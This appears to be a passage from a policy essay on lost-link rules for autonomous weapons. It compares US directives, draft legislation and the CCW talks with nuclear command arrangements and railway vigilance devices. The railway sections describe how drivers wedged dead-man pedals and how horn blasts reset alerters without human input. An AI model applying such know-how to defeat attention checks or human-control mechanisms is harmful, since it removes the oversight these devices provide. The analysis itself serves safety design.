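The newer text is stricter in another respect. Both versions require a weapon to finish its engagement within the time that commanders and operators intend. If it couldn't, the 2012 directive required it to terminate the engagement or "seek" further human input before continuing. The 2023 directive replaces "seek" with "obtain". A jammed weapon can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but under the newer wording it must receive that input before it continues. The 2023 version also adds geographic limits and other operational constraints.

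| What the weapon does after losing contact | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a target that an operator selected | Allowed, within the intended time | Allowed, within the intended time and area |
| Semi-autonomous drone selects a new target | Needs senior approval | Probably needs senior approval, as an autonomous mode |
| Autonomous weapon searches for targets on land | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
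| Reaches its time limit | Must stop or seek human input | Must stop or obtain operator input |
| Reaches the edge of its area | No explicit rule | Must stop or obtain operator input |

Commanders set these limits, and neither version of the directive sets a maximum. A commander could give a munition with 40 minutes of endurance a 40-minute limit, which would never stop it before its battery ran out. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 American diplomats said it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. Officials could therefore accept a weapon whose users exercise all their judgement before launch.

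The definition of failure also allows either default, continuing or stopping. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 directive already counted communications degradation among the causes of failure. The Department of Defense says in the 2023 text that minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That supports the case for continuing, but a drone that stops only when it loses contact still engages targets the rest of the time, so the definition also allows stopping. Under the definition, the aim is not zero risk, and officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

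The same definition creates a problem for weapons under human supervision. The 2023 directive exempts some of them from senior review if they defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or deployed drones against attacking missiles and other equipment. To count as supervised, a weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements even when it fails, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a remote launcher that nobody can stop once its link is jammed doesn't qualify for the exemption. This matters more than it did in 2012 because the 2023 text extends the exemption to launchers located away from the base they protect.

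The directive doesn't apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. The second exemption might cover a fiber-optic attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cancel the general rule that a weapon must stop at its limits.

### The update due in September 2026

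The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, but as of early December no new text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so a rule for lost links could exist without being public.

The order contains nothing specific on lost communications. The White House asked for an update that respects the chain of command, followed by yearly reviews. Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, and it includes a rule to stop suppliers from disabling systems that the armed forces depend on.

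Its definitions suggest conflicting defaults for a lost link. AI systems must be designed to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either with a weapon that has lost contact, which favours a default that stops it. The systems must also be "robust", meaning that they keep up a level of performance even outside their intended operating conditions, which favours a weapon that keeps operating when jammed. The revised directive will have to specify which requirement takes priority when the link fails, or leave the choice to commanders again.

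Public statements don't settle whether an authorization outlasts the loss of contact. A defense official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text doesn't require that, since it allows senior officials to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he saw a chance for Congress to put the human role in the use of force into law.

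### The Senate and House bills

Both chambers address the directive in their drafts of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, that version would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to allow human supervision, with methods for intervention or termination. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

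The bill's effect on a weapon that has lost contact depends on what counts as a method of termination. If the method must let a person stop the weapon at any moment, no weapon that keeps operating without a link would comply, and the bill would be much stricter than the 2023 directive. If a preset timer is enough, an expiring authorization would comply easily, and so might a weapon with a time limit of several hours. The Senate text also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

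The bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could supply some of the evidence that accident reports on lost-link programs don't provide, especially if the Pentagon also recorded cases in which nothing went wrong. Testing may be harder to improve, because the bill would give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office while the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

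The House committee's version is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the decisions to the department. As of the summer, neither version had passed Congress, and the Arms Control Association said the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path. If Congress adopts the House approach, the rule for lost links will probably remain policy, which a later defense secretary can change without a vote.

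### British and Chinese policy

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through setting the system's operating parameters. Under the second option, a weapon that loses contact can remain under human control in the British sense if somebody set suitable limits before launch. The policy has no fixed rule for which limits are suitable, so an officer would have to judge them case by case.

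China treats the inability to stop a weapon as a reason to ban it only when the weapon also has other features. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and can evolve through learning beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. A drone that hunts tanks after losing its link could fall outside the ban because it doesn't learn during the flight, or because its operators could have stopped it before the jamming began.

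### The November 2026 talks in Geneva

States that wanted an international rule hoped to get a mandate for one at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. A count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests they had wide support. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

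Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Austria and other supporters of a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

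On 21 November, negotiators announced a deal under which states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The instrument could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

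The CCW is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on lost contact before 2028, and any member could still block one then. States that want a rule sooner could write a treaty elsewhere. Many governments did this for mines because they thought Amended Protocol II was too weak. They left the consensus process and agreed on a full ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they might well stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

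## Nuclear forces cut off from command

Governments are still arguing over rules for drones that lose contact, but since the 1950s nuclear powers have had to decide what their own forces should do by default when cut off from command. They feared that an enemy could disarm a country without hitting most of its weapons, by killing the leaders who give orders or destroying the radios that transmit those orders. They also feared that a crew cut off from its leaders might start a nuclear war by mistake. A default that reduces one of these dangers often increases the other.

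### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that the "always/never dilemma" is at the heart of nuclear command. Leaders must always be able to use the weapons, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy will be tempted to strike first. But nobody must ever set one off by accident or without permission.

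Some protections against accidents barely reduce readiness. American warheads contain sensors that block a detonation unless they register the physical effects of a real attack, such as spin and changes in altitude, in the right order. A warhead that falls off a lorry therefore shouldn't explode, but one on its way to a target still will. Protections that rely on a message from higher command reduce readiness more, because the message may not arrive. Feaver describes a system that becomes unusable in this way as failing "impotent", which is worse than failing safe. People who want drones to continue their missions object for the same reason to a drone that flies home whenever someone jams it.

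### Bombers that needed an order to go on

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command wanted to get its bombers off the ground before Soviet missiles could hit them, but a radar warning might be false. Its answer was a procedure called positive control:

1. On a warning, the bombers take off and fly towards their targets.
2. They go no farther than a set point outside Soviet territory.
3. A crew that receives a coded order to go, and confirms that it is genuine, flies on to the target.
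4. A crew that hears nothing turns back.

The air force first called this procedure "fail safe" because the bombers would return home if their radios failed. But an enemy could have stopped the attack by blocking the order to proceed, just as a jammer can stop drones that return when they lose contact. The United States responded by spending heavily on the communication link rather than letting crews continue without the order. From 1961 to 1990, it always had an aircraft in the air with a general on board who could send the order if the headquarters was destroyed.

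The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, written under President Eisenhower, covers retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States. It required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. A crew already ordered to attack continues if it hears nothing, so jamming a recall makes the target's destruction more likely. Jamming the original attack order would instead save the target, because a crew still waiting for that order would not attack. Missiles cannot be recalled, so leaders have to make the whole decision before launch.

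### Locks that need a code

Positive control relied on crews obeying the rule. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both US and allied forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

An attached White House memo listed several possible aims in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single psychotic individual, and a harder one was to stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission at a time of high tension. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, writes that the original motive was to control weapons in the hands of allies.

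The early locks were simple. One type had a single four-digit code, according to an official description on the website The President and the Bomb. Someone who tried a new code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so the lock gave guards time to react but couldn't replace them.

A unit that loses contact can use its weapon only if it has already received the code. The protection therefore depends on when leaders release the codes, and in a crisis they may be tempted to release them early in case they can't later. The codes also don't expire, unlike the short grants of authority proposed for drones.

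Feaver warns that strict controls can be self-defeating, because a unit has an incentive to get round rules that might stop it from doing its job, and its superiors may not know. Drone crews would have the same incentive if a cautious default stopped too many of their attacks, and they could probably change a drone's settings more easily than a missile crew could bypass a PAL.

### Authority in advance for cut-off commanders

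Eisenhower had also authorized a few top commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time or no way to reach the president. These commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

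The instructions described major attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as missiles fired at the United States from submarines or a large assault on a major American force abroad. Losing contact with command was not enough on its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case in which approved procedures have confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the Joint Chiefs can't be reached.

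Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording because he worried that a commander might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". But as Burr notes, the authority also covered non-nuclear attacks on American forces. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

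The authority Eisenhower gave commanders to retaliate began when they lost contact with the president and ended when they could reach him or a successor. An expiring authorization for a drone works in almost the opposite way, since it runs out after contact fails. Eisenhower's arrangement made a strike on Washington less attractive because killing the president wouldn't have prevented retaliation, but it meant accepting that a general who was cut off might misread the situation.

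Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability if their command systems delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis. More people can then use the weapons by mistake, when they have most reason to expect an attack.

### The prime minister's letter

Britain has a version of this for submarine captains. According to the New Statesman, a new prime minister usually writes four letters within a few days of taking office, one for each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. A captain would open the letter only if an attack had destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unread, according to Forces News.

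The anthropologist Gusterson cites a newspaper report of four possible instructions in the letters: retaliate, stand down, help a surviving ally, or leave it to the captain's judgement. An attacker can't know which one a prime minister has chosen, so it can't count on a letter that forbids retaliation, though some of the letters may well have done so. For the system to work, the crew must be able to fire without a code from London, so the weapons can't have the protection of a permissive action link (PAL), which would block a launch without one.

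Thin Pinstriped Line (2024), a British defence blog, argues that the letters matter much less than their near-mythical reputation suggests. They are still useful here because they separate two decisions. The prime minister decides in advance what to do if the state is gone, and the captain has to judge whether it is.

The captain reportedly makes a series of checks, one of which is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A missing radio station is weak evidence by itself, since a faulty aerial would have the same effect. The value of several checks can be worked out. Let *a* be the chance that an attack has happened, and *f* the chance of the same silence if it hasn't. If an attack always causes silence, the chance that silence means an attack is

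*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the silence | Chance of the same silence without an attack | Chance of attack given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one signal missing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| Peacetime, two independent signals missing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, one signal missing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
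| Crisis, submarine too deep to receive signals | 1 in 100 | Certain | 1% |

A second signal helps only if it can fail independently of the first. If both reach the submarine through the same aerial, one fault can cut off both. The same silence is far more alarming in a crisis, and although a crew that would be out of contact anyway learns nothing from it, frightened people may not reason that way.

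### Perimeter and the legend of the automatic machine

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Many descriptions say that a computer would launch the missiles without any human involvement. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, helped to spread that idea in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), where he wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead.

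The hardware is fairly well documented. Blair reports that US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The launches turned out to be a test of the system. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, draws on interviews with former Soviet officials. One of them, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Soviet missile forces, said that command rockets would fly from specially hardened silos and transmit launch codes to all the remaining missiles.

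The evidence about what would launch the command rockets is contradictory. In December 1992 Korobushin said the system was in place and a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off without anyone pushing a button. When asked about accidental triggers such as earthquakes, he said the system was switched off and the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed the automatic trigger but that it "never was realized". Surikov said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the recommendation of a trusted adviser, Korobushin himself.

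Other testimony supports Surikov. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers there who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. In the most widely accepted account, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If contact with the leaders then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority would pass to these officers, who would decide whether to launch the command rockets.

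I find this account more convincing than the automatic one, partly because Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, but it rests mainly on interviews. RAND still treats Perimeter as automated and lists a false indication of attack as one way a nuclear war could start by accident. If there is a crew, the officers would also have to believe the false reading.

Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general quoted by Russian Defense Policy, says the system still works and that Russia has improved it. There is no public proof that the newer version keeps people in the same role. Yesin also admits that few missiles might survive for it to launch.

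### Submarine B-59

The best-known case of a nuclear-armed crew out of contact comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy hunted them without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October its ships and aircraft surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

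The crew knew very little about events above. Moscow sent messages to the submarines at a fixed time each day, which was mid-afternoon near Cuba (Drent, 2003, *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*). To receive them, a submarine had to raise an aerial in daylight while American aircraft were searching for it. Another of the four submarines needed 48 attempts to send one report. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, recalled that the crews followed the crisis through scraps of American public radio (Arkhipov, 1997, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*).

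Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept group, gave the most famous account. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes temperatures above 45 degrees, men fainting from bad air, and explosions that sounded like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach the General Staff, so he ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. After talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, he surfaced instead.

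Historians broadly accept that the submarine came close to using the torpedo, but important details are disputed:

- **When Savitsky gave the order.** Orlov places it underwater. The National Security Archive (2022) gives more weight to a moment after B-59 surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft dazzled the men on the tower and Savitsky thought that they were attacking. Peace News, summarising work by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that two other officers remembered an order on both occasions.
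- **What stopped him.** In the later version, a signals officer got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and blocked Savitsky's way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Arkhipov's own account mentions neither the nuclear torpedo nor his part in the decision.
- **Whether the crew knew the signal.** Drent writes that Moscow had relayed the American surfacing procedure. The submarine commanders said in interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).
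- **Who could authorize the torpedo.** In one Russian account that Drent cites, only the defence minister could. The 2012 account describes oral instructions to use it if an American attack tore open the hull. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reports that Arkhipov told Savitsky this condition hadn't been met.
- **Whether three officers had to agree.** Peace News describes their consent as a requirement, while Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls it a private agreement among the three.

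On either version of the timing, Savitsky had ambiguous evidence of an attack and no way to check it with Moscow. His lack of contact was almost no evidence of war, because a submarine in his position would have been cut off either way. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and broken equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis.

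### Why fear for the leaders favours fail-deadly designs

A state could lose its chance to retaliate if an attack kills the only people who can order a launch. To prevent this, it can try to launch before the enemy's missiles land or arrange for someone else to launch afterwards, but both choices make an accident more dangerous.

Soviet planners prepared mainly for the first. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact and that radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles took a minute to get ready, the Soviet Union would have had less than three minutes left before impact. Planners also worried about American Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, said that these could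 reach the leadership in Moscow but not most Soviet missiles, so he saw the leaders as their only possible target.

In a 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Winnefeld, the American admiral who had watched the runaway Fire Scout helicopter in 2010, described two mistakes a president could make: failing to respond to a real attack, or launching missiles that nobody can recall in response to a false alarm. Time pressure makes both mistakes more likely, especially if the president believes that the only options are to launch at once or do nothing. Winnefeld wants presidents to have the option of a delayed response.

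Perimeter may have been meant to provide a similar delay. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a magazine interview in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said the system was supposed to restrain their own leaders. Leaders who were sure of retaliating later through a fail-deadly system did not have to launch on an uncertain warning.

Perimeter could provide this benefit even if the Americans didn't know about it, but it could deter them only if they did. Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret. While secret, it carried the risk of an accidental launch without discouraging an American attack.

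Feaver also thinks that the best reforms give leaders more time, for example through better communications with their advisers. But a procedure so slow that the weapons become unusable could tempt an enemy to strike first. He adds that engineers have for decades been able to remove people from the launch sequence, and that every generation of American leaders has considered doing so extremely foolish. On B-59, if the later accounts are right, a man stuck in a hatch caused a delay of only moments, which gave someone time to look again.

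### How well the comparison fits drones

The case for fail-deadly nuclear forces depends on the danger of losing everything in one strike. When a drone turns back, an army loses one attack and can often send another drone. The argument applies more strongly to drones when one default governs a whole force. If jamming stopped every drone defending Taiwan on the first day of an invasion, the defenders might not get a second chance. Drones can also threaten nuclear forces directly, as in Operation Spiderweb, when they hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

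Because less is at stake with drones, some mistakes are tolerable that would be unthinkable with nuclear weapons, but there are so many drones that mistakes are far more frequent. If a rule leads to a wrongful attack once in every 10,000 lost links, a submarine force that loses contact 40 times a year would expect one such attack in 250 years. An army whose drones lose contact 100,000 times a month would expect ten a month. Commanders therefore cannot realistically expect drones never to make a wrongful attack, and have to decide what rate they will accept.

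Frequent jamming also makes silence much less informative. A general who can't reach Washington by any route has some reason to think that something terrible has happened. A drone over the front in Ukraine loses its signal because of a jammer, a ridge or a bad antenna. Its commander is almost certainly alive and may be trying to call off the attack. This is a strong reason not to let a lost link add to a drone's authority, as it added to the authority of Eisenhower's commanders. Letting a drone finish an attack that an operator has already approved is easier to defend, because the loss of contact gives it no new permission.

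The nuclear arrangements that allowed an attack after contact failed also required evidence beyond the loss of contact. Eisenhower's commanders could strike only after a major attack, British captains must make several checks, and Perimeter's officers would have had signs of nuclear explosions. A drone designer could similarly require a fresh identification of the target as well as a valid order. The designer could also adopt Eisenhower's rule that delegated authority ends once contact returns, so that a drone back in contact needs approval before it attacks.

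The hardest part of these arrangements to reproduce in an autonomous weapon is the person at the end of the chain. In all of them except the automatic version of Perimeter, someone could still doubt the evidence or refuse to fire. Arkhipov could correct Savitsky because he was looking at something the captain hadn't seen. Most attack drones have nobody aboard, and a second drone that checks the first is a poor substitute if both run the same software.

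## Dead-man's switches and vigilance devices on railways

An expiring authorization keeps a person in charge of a drone only if each renewal shows that someone competent is still paying attention. Railways have wanted similar proof from drivers since the early days of electric trains, because a driver who collapses at the controls can kill everyone on board. They use dead-man's switches and vigilance devices to get it, and accidents have exposed weaknesses in both.

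### How the two devices work

A dead-man's control is a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold in position while the train moves. If the driver lets go, it cuts the power and applies the brakes at once. It works well when a driver falls off the seat or leaves the cab.

A vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, requires a fresh action at intervals. A typical one works like this:

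1. A timer starts after the driver's last action.
2. If the driver does nothing for a set time, a light comes on.
3. If the driver still does nothing, an alarm sounds.
4. If the alarm gets no response either, the device cuts the power and brakes the train.

The common version of the German system, Sifa, combines the two ideas by requiring the driver to hold down a pedal or button and release it briefly every 30 seconds. The European Union's technical rules for locomotives and passenger trains, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), let each railway choose a time limit within a range. The American rule for freight locomotives, which FindLaw reproduces, bases the limit on speed.

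| System | Time allowed without a fresh action | Warning before the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sifa, common version | 30 seconds before the first warning | Light, then a few seconds of sound |
| EU rules | 5 to 60 seconds before braking | Required, in a form the designer chooses |
| US freight locomotives | 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, so 96 seconds at 25 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph, before the alarm sounds | On newer locomotives, a light at least 5 seconds before the alarm |

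The American formula, 2,400/*v* seconds for a train travelling at *v* miles per hour, sets a distance of two-thirds of a mile at any speed. An army could set the length of a weapon's authorization in the same way, since a faster drone can reach more places that nobody has checked in the same time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover two-thirds of a mile in about 21 seconds.

### The pedal at Waterfall

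On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power. About 70 seconds after the driver's last likely action, it entered a curve at 117 kilometres an hour and overturned. The crash killed the driver and six passengers, and Railway Gazette reports that it injured 42 people. According to Research Data Australia, a special commission of inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs then kept the dead-man's pedal in position.

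The official safety investigation, NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, explains how a limp leg could hold the pedal in place. The driver had to keep it in a central position, because too much or too little pressure would trigger the emergency brakes. Investigators measured the forces on this train and five others and found that setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 to 10 kilograms. Once set, it stayed in position until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

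This gap is a form of hysteresis, as in Oktenli's rule for restoring a weapon's permission. It kept the train from making an emergency stop every time the driver's foot shifted. But it also meant that a leg could keep the train moving with about half the force the driver first had to apply.

The investigators then recruited three police officers who matched the driver's height and his weight of about 118 kilograms, and had them pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. If a person weighed over 110 kilograms and had both feet forward, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in position. Someone as heavy as the driver could also hold it there with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or shoe wedged against the equipment. Tests in a moving train confirmed the results. The tests showed that the pedal could fail, but three volunteers were too few to show how often it would.

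The railway had known about the weakness for years. An instructor reported in 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. In 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kilograms. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that covered the inquiry, an expert testified that he had recommended a vigilance device. A rail committee reportedly rejected the idea because its members assumed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot loose, an assumption that the tests in the moving train contradict.

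Some drivers had also deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. The investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars of a random sample. In eight of them, someone had added a gum-like substance that would stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were more likely to have made them. Drivers had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain from the dead-man's system, which gave them a reason to bypass it. Feaver's warning that nuclear crews have an incentive to bypass strict controls applies to train crews too.

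The investigation concluded that a modern vigilance device could have prevented the crash by braking the train before the curve. But on a shorter stretch of track, a train could overturn before the device had finished its cycle of warnings. A dead-man's pedal reacts faster, so the investigators didn't regard a vigilance device as a complete replacement for it.

The special commission recommended in 2005 that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. The Australian rail safety regulator's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (ONRSR, 2018) records that the state government supported this in principle. The government said Sydney's passenger operator already met the standard on all but one class of train, through combinations of dead-man's controls, vigilance devices and trackside equipment that stops trains. On that older class,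 the guard rode with the driver until new trains arrived. Safety investigators also told the railway to fix the pedals urgently, and told all operators to make sure drivers couldn't use cab equipment to defeat them.

A weapon's equivalent of the pedal would be a switch at the ground station that an operator sets to "permit" and leaves there. The station could keep renewing permission for an attack after the operator had fainted or walked out. A button that the operator has to hold down would be better, but a bag or a tired hand could keep it down. A new press every few minutes is stronger evidence that the operator is present and conscious, because a dead weight can't produce it.

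EU rules treat a driver as inactive if they hold any single action for longer than a set limit, which can be at most 60 seconds. On US lines without certain automatic signalling systems, older passenger locomotives could have either a dead-man's switch or a vigilance device called an alerter, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* requires an alerter on those ordered since September 2000.

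### Horn blasts that reset the timer

A fresh signal is useful evidence only if it comes from a person. At about 2:30 a.m. on 17 August 2014, two freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, after the southbound train passed a warning signal and then a stop signal. The southbound train's engineer (the driver) and conductor both died. US investigators found that both had probably been asleep, according to *Fatigue and sleep apnea played a role in fatal train collision*, from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM).

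The southbound train probably had an alerter that its own horn could reset. Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reconstructs the last five minutes:

1. Nearly five minutes before the crash, the engineer switched on an automatic horn, which repeats the pattern of blasts that American trains sound at road crossings.
2. The horn ran for just over four minutes. On this type of locomotive, every blast restarted the alerter's timer, although a person had triggered only the first.
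3. During that time there were two periods in which the alerter could otherwise have sounded.
4. The engineer turned the horn off 44 seconds before the collision. At the train's speed of 45 mph, the alerter needed 53 seconds without a reset, so it still didn't sound.

Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, said the alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). The crash destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, so the reconstruction relies on another locomotive in the train and on tests of a similar one. The Federal Railroad Administration couldn't determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision.

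The fault affected a series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives, which the railroad then modified. Current US rules allow the horn to reset the timer only when the engineer moves the control by hand.

A drone's ground station could have the same fault on a larger scale. Its software may reconnect the video, recalculate a route or move a camera without anyone touching the controls. If any of these events counts as a sign of the operator's attention, the station can keep sending the weapon valid renewals of permission while the operator sleeps. Designers would need to list the few human actions that count and exclude everything else. Testers could then leave the controls alone while the software ran, and check that permission still ended on time.

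### Prompts that people answer by habit

People can also answer a prompt without thinking. In East Germany, drivers fell asleep in several serious accidents while the Sifa pedal somehow kept moving as expected. The railway then introduced a version that shows a light at random times and distances, and the driver has to press a button to acknowledge it. Moving a foot in a steady rhythm doesn't satisfy this version, though a drowsy driver might still press the button by reflex.

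A 30-second interval means up to 120 responses an hour, and almost none of them involves a decision. Shortening the interval can make matters worse if it strengthens the habit. Let *h* be the chance that an inattentive operator answers a prompt anyway. On average, the first miss then comes at prompt number

1 / (1 − *h*)

The table uses invented values of *h* that rise as prompts become more frequent.

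| Time between prompts | Chance of a habitual answer | Average time until the first miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 99% | About 17 minutes |

The system with the most frequent prompts takes the longest to detect that nobody is paying attention. If *h* stayed at 50% throughout, more frequent prompts would reveal inattention sooner, so the result depends on how quickly people form the habit. The accidents show that people respond out of habit but not how often, so an army would have to measure the rate with its own operators.

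Designers can reduce the number of prompts by counting ordinary work as a response. An American alerter restarts its timer when the engineer moves the throttle, operates certain brake controls or sounds the horn or bell. At least three of the six qualifying actions must work as resets at any time, so an engineer who is busy driving rarely needs the separate reset button. On Czech and Slovak railways, the cab equipment instead checks that the driver is alert when the next signal calls for attention, such as a signal to slow down.

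Both ideas could work at a ground station. Marking a target again on fresh video is better evidence of attention than pressing "renew", and a vehicle entering the target area is a better reason to prompt the operator than elapsed time. But an action would have to count as evidence of attention only for the weapon it concerns, because an operator who controls ten drones may be working hard on one and not have looked at the other nine for several minutes.

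Workload also limits how many prompts an operator can handle. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau warned that vigilance devices might be less effective on busy city railways because of the dense traffic and the demands on drivers. An operator during an attack is probably at least as busy, and may dismiss a prompt just to clear the screen.

### Competence needs separate checks

At best, a recent response shows that someone was able to respond. The engineer at Hoxie turned off the horn by hand less than a minute before the collision, just after a road crossing, but he had not acted on the warning signal. Turning off the horn was a human action, but it didn't show whether he knew where his train was allowed to go.

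Railways therefore check competence in other ways, such as training, licences and medical examinations. They also use automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is going too fast or about to pass a stop signal, even if the driver seems alert. The Waterfall commission recommended it for Sydney in 2005. In March 2018 the project was still unfinished, with a target date of May 2021.

The military counterpart is a set of limits on area, time and target type that the weapon enforces even while the operator keeps renewing its authority. These limits don't improve the operator's judgement, but they restrict how much damage a confused operator can authorize.

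A second person is another possible check. At Waterfall, the railway relied on the guard at the back of the train to stop it if the driver collapsed. The guard had an emergency brake but hadn't been trained to recognize a runaway train, and he was probably very tired. He realized something was wrong only when the train didn't slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Some junior guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers. An army that gives a second operator the power to stop an attack would need to have that operator practise using it, including against a more senior colleague.

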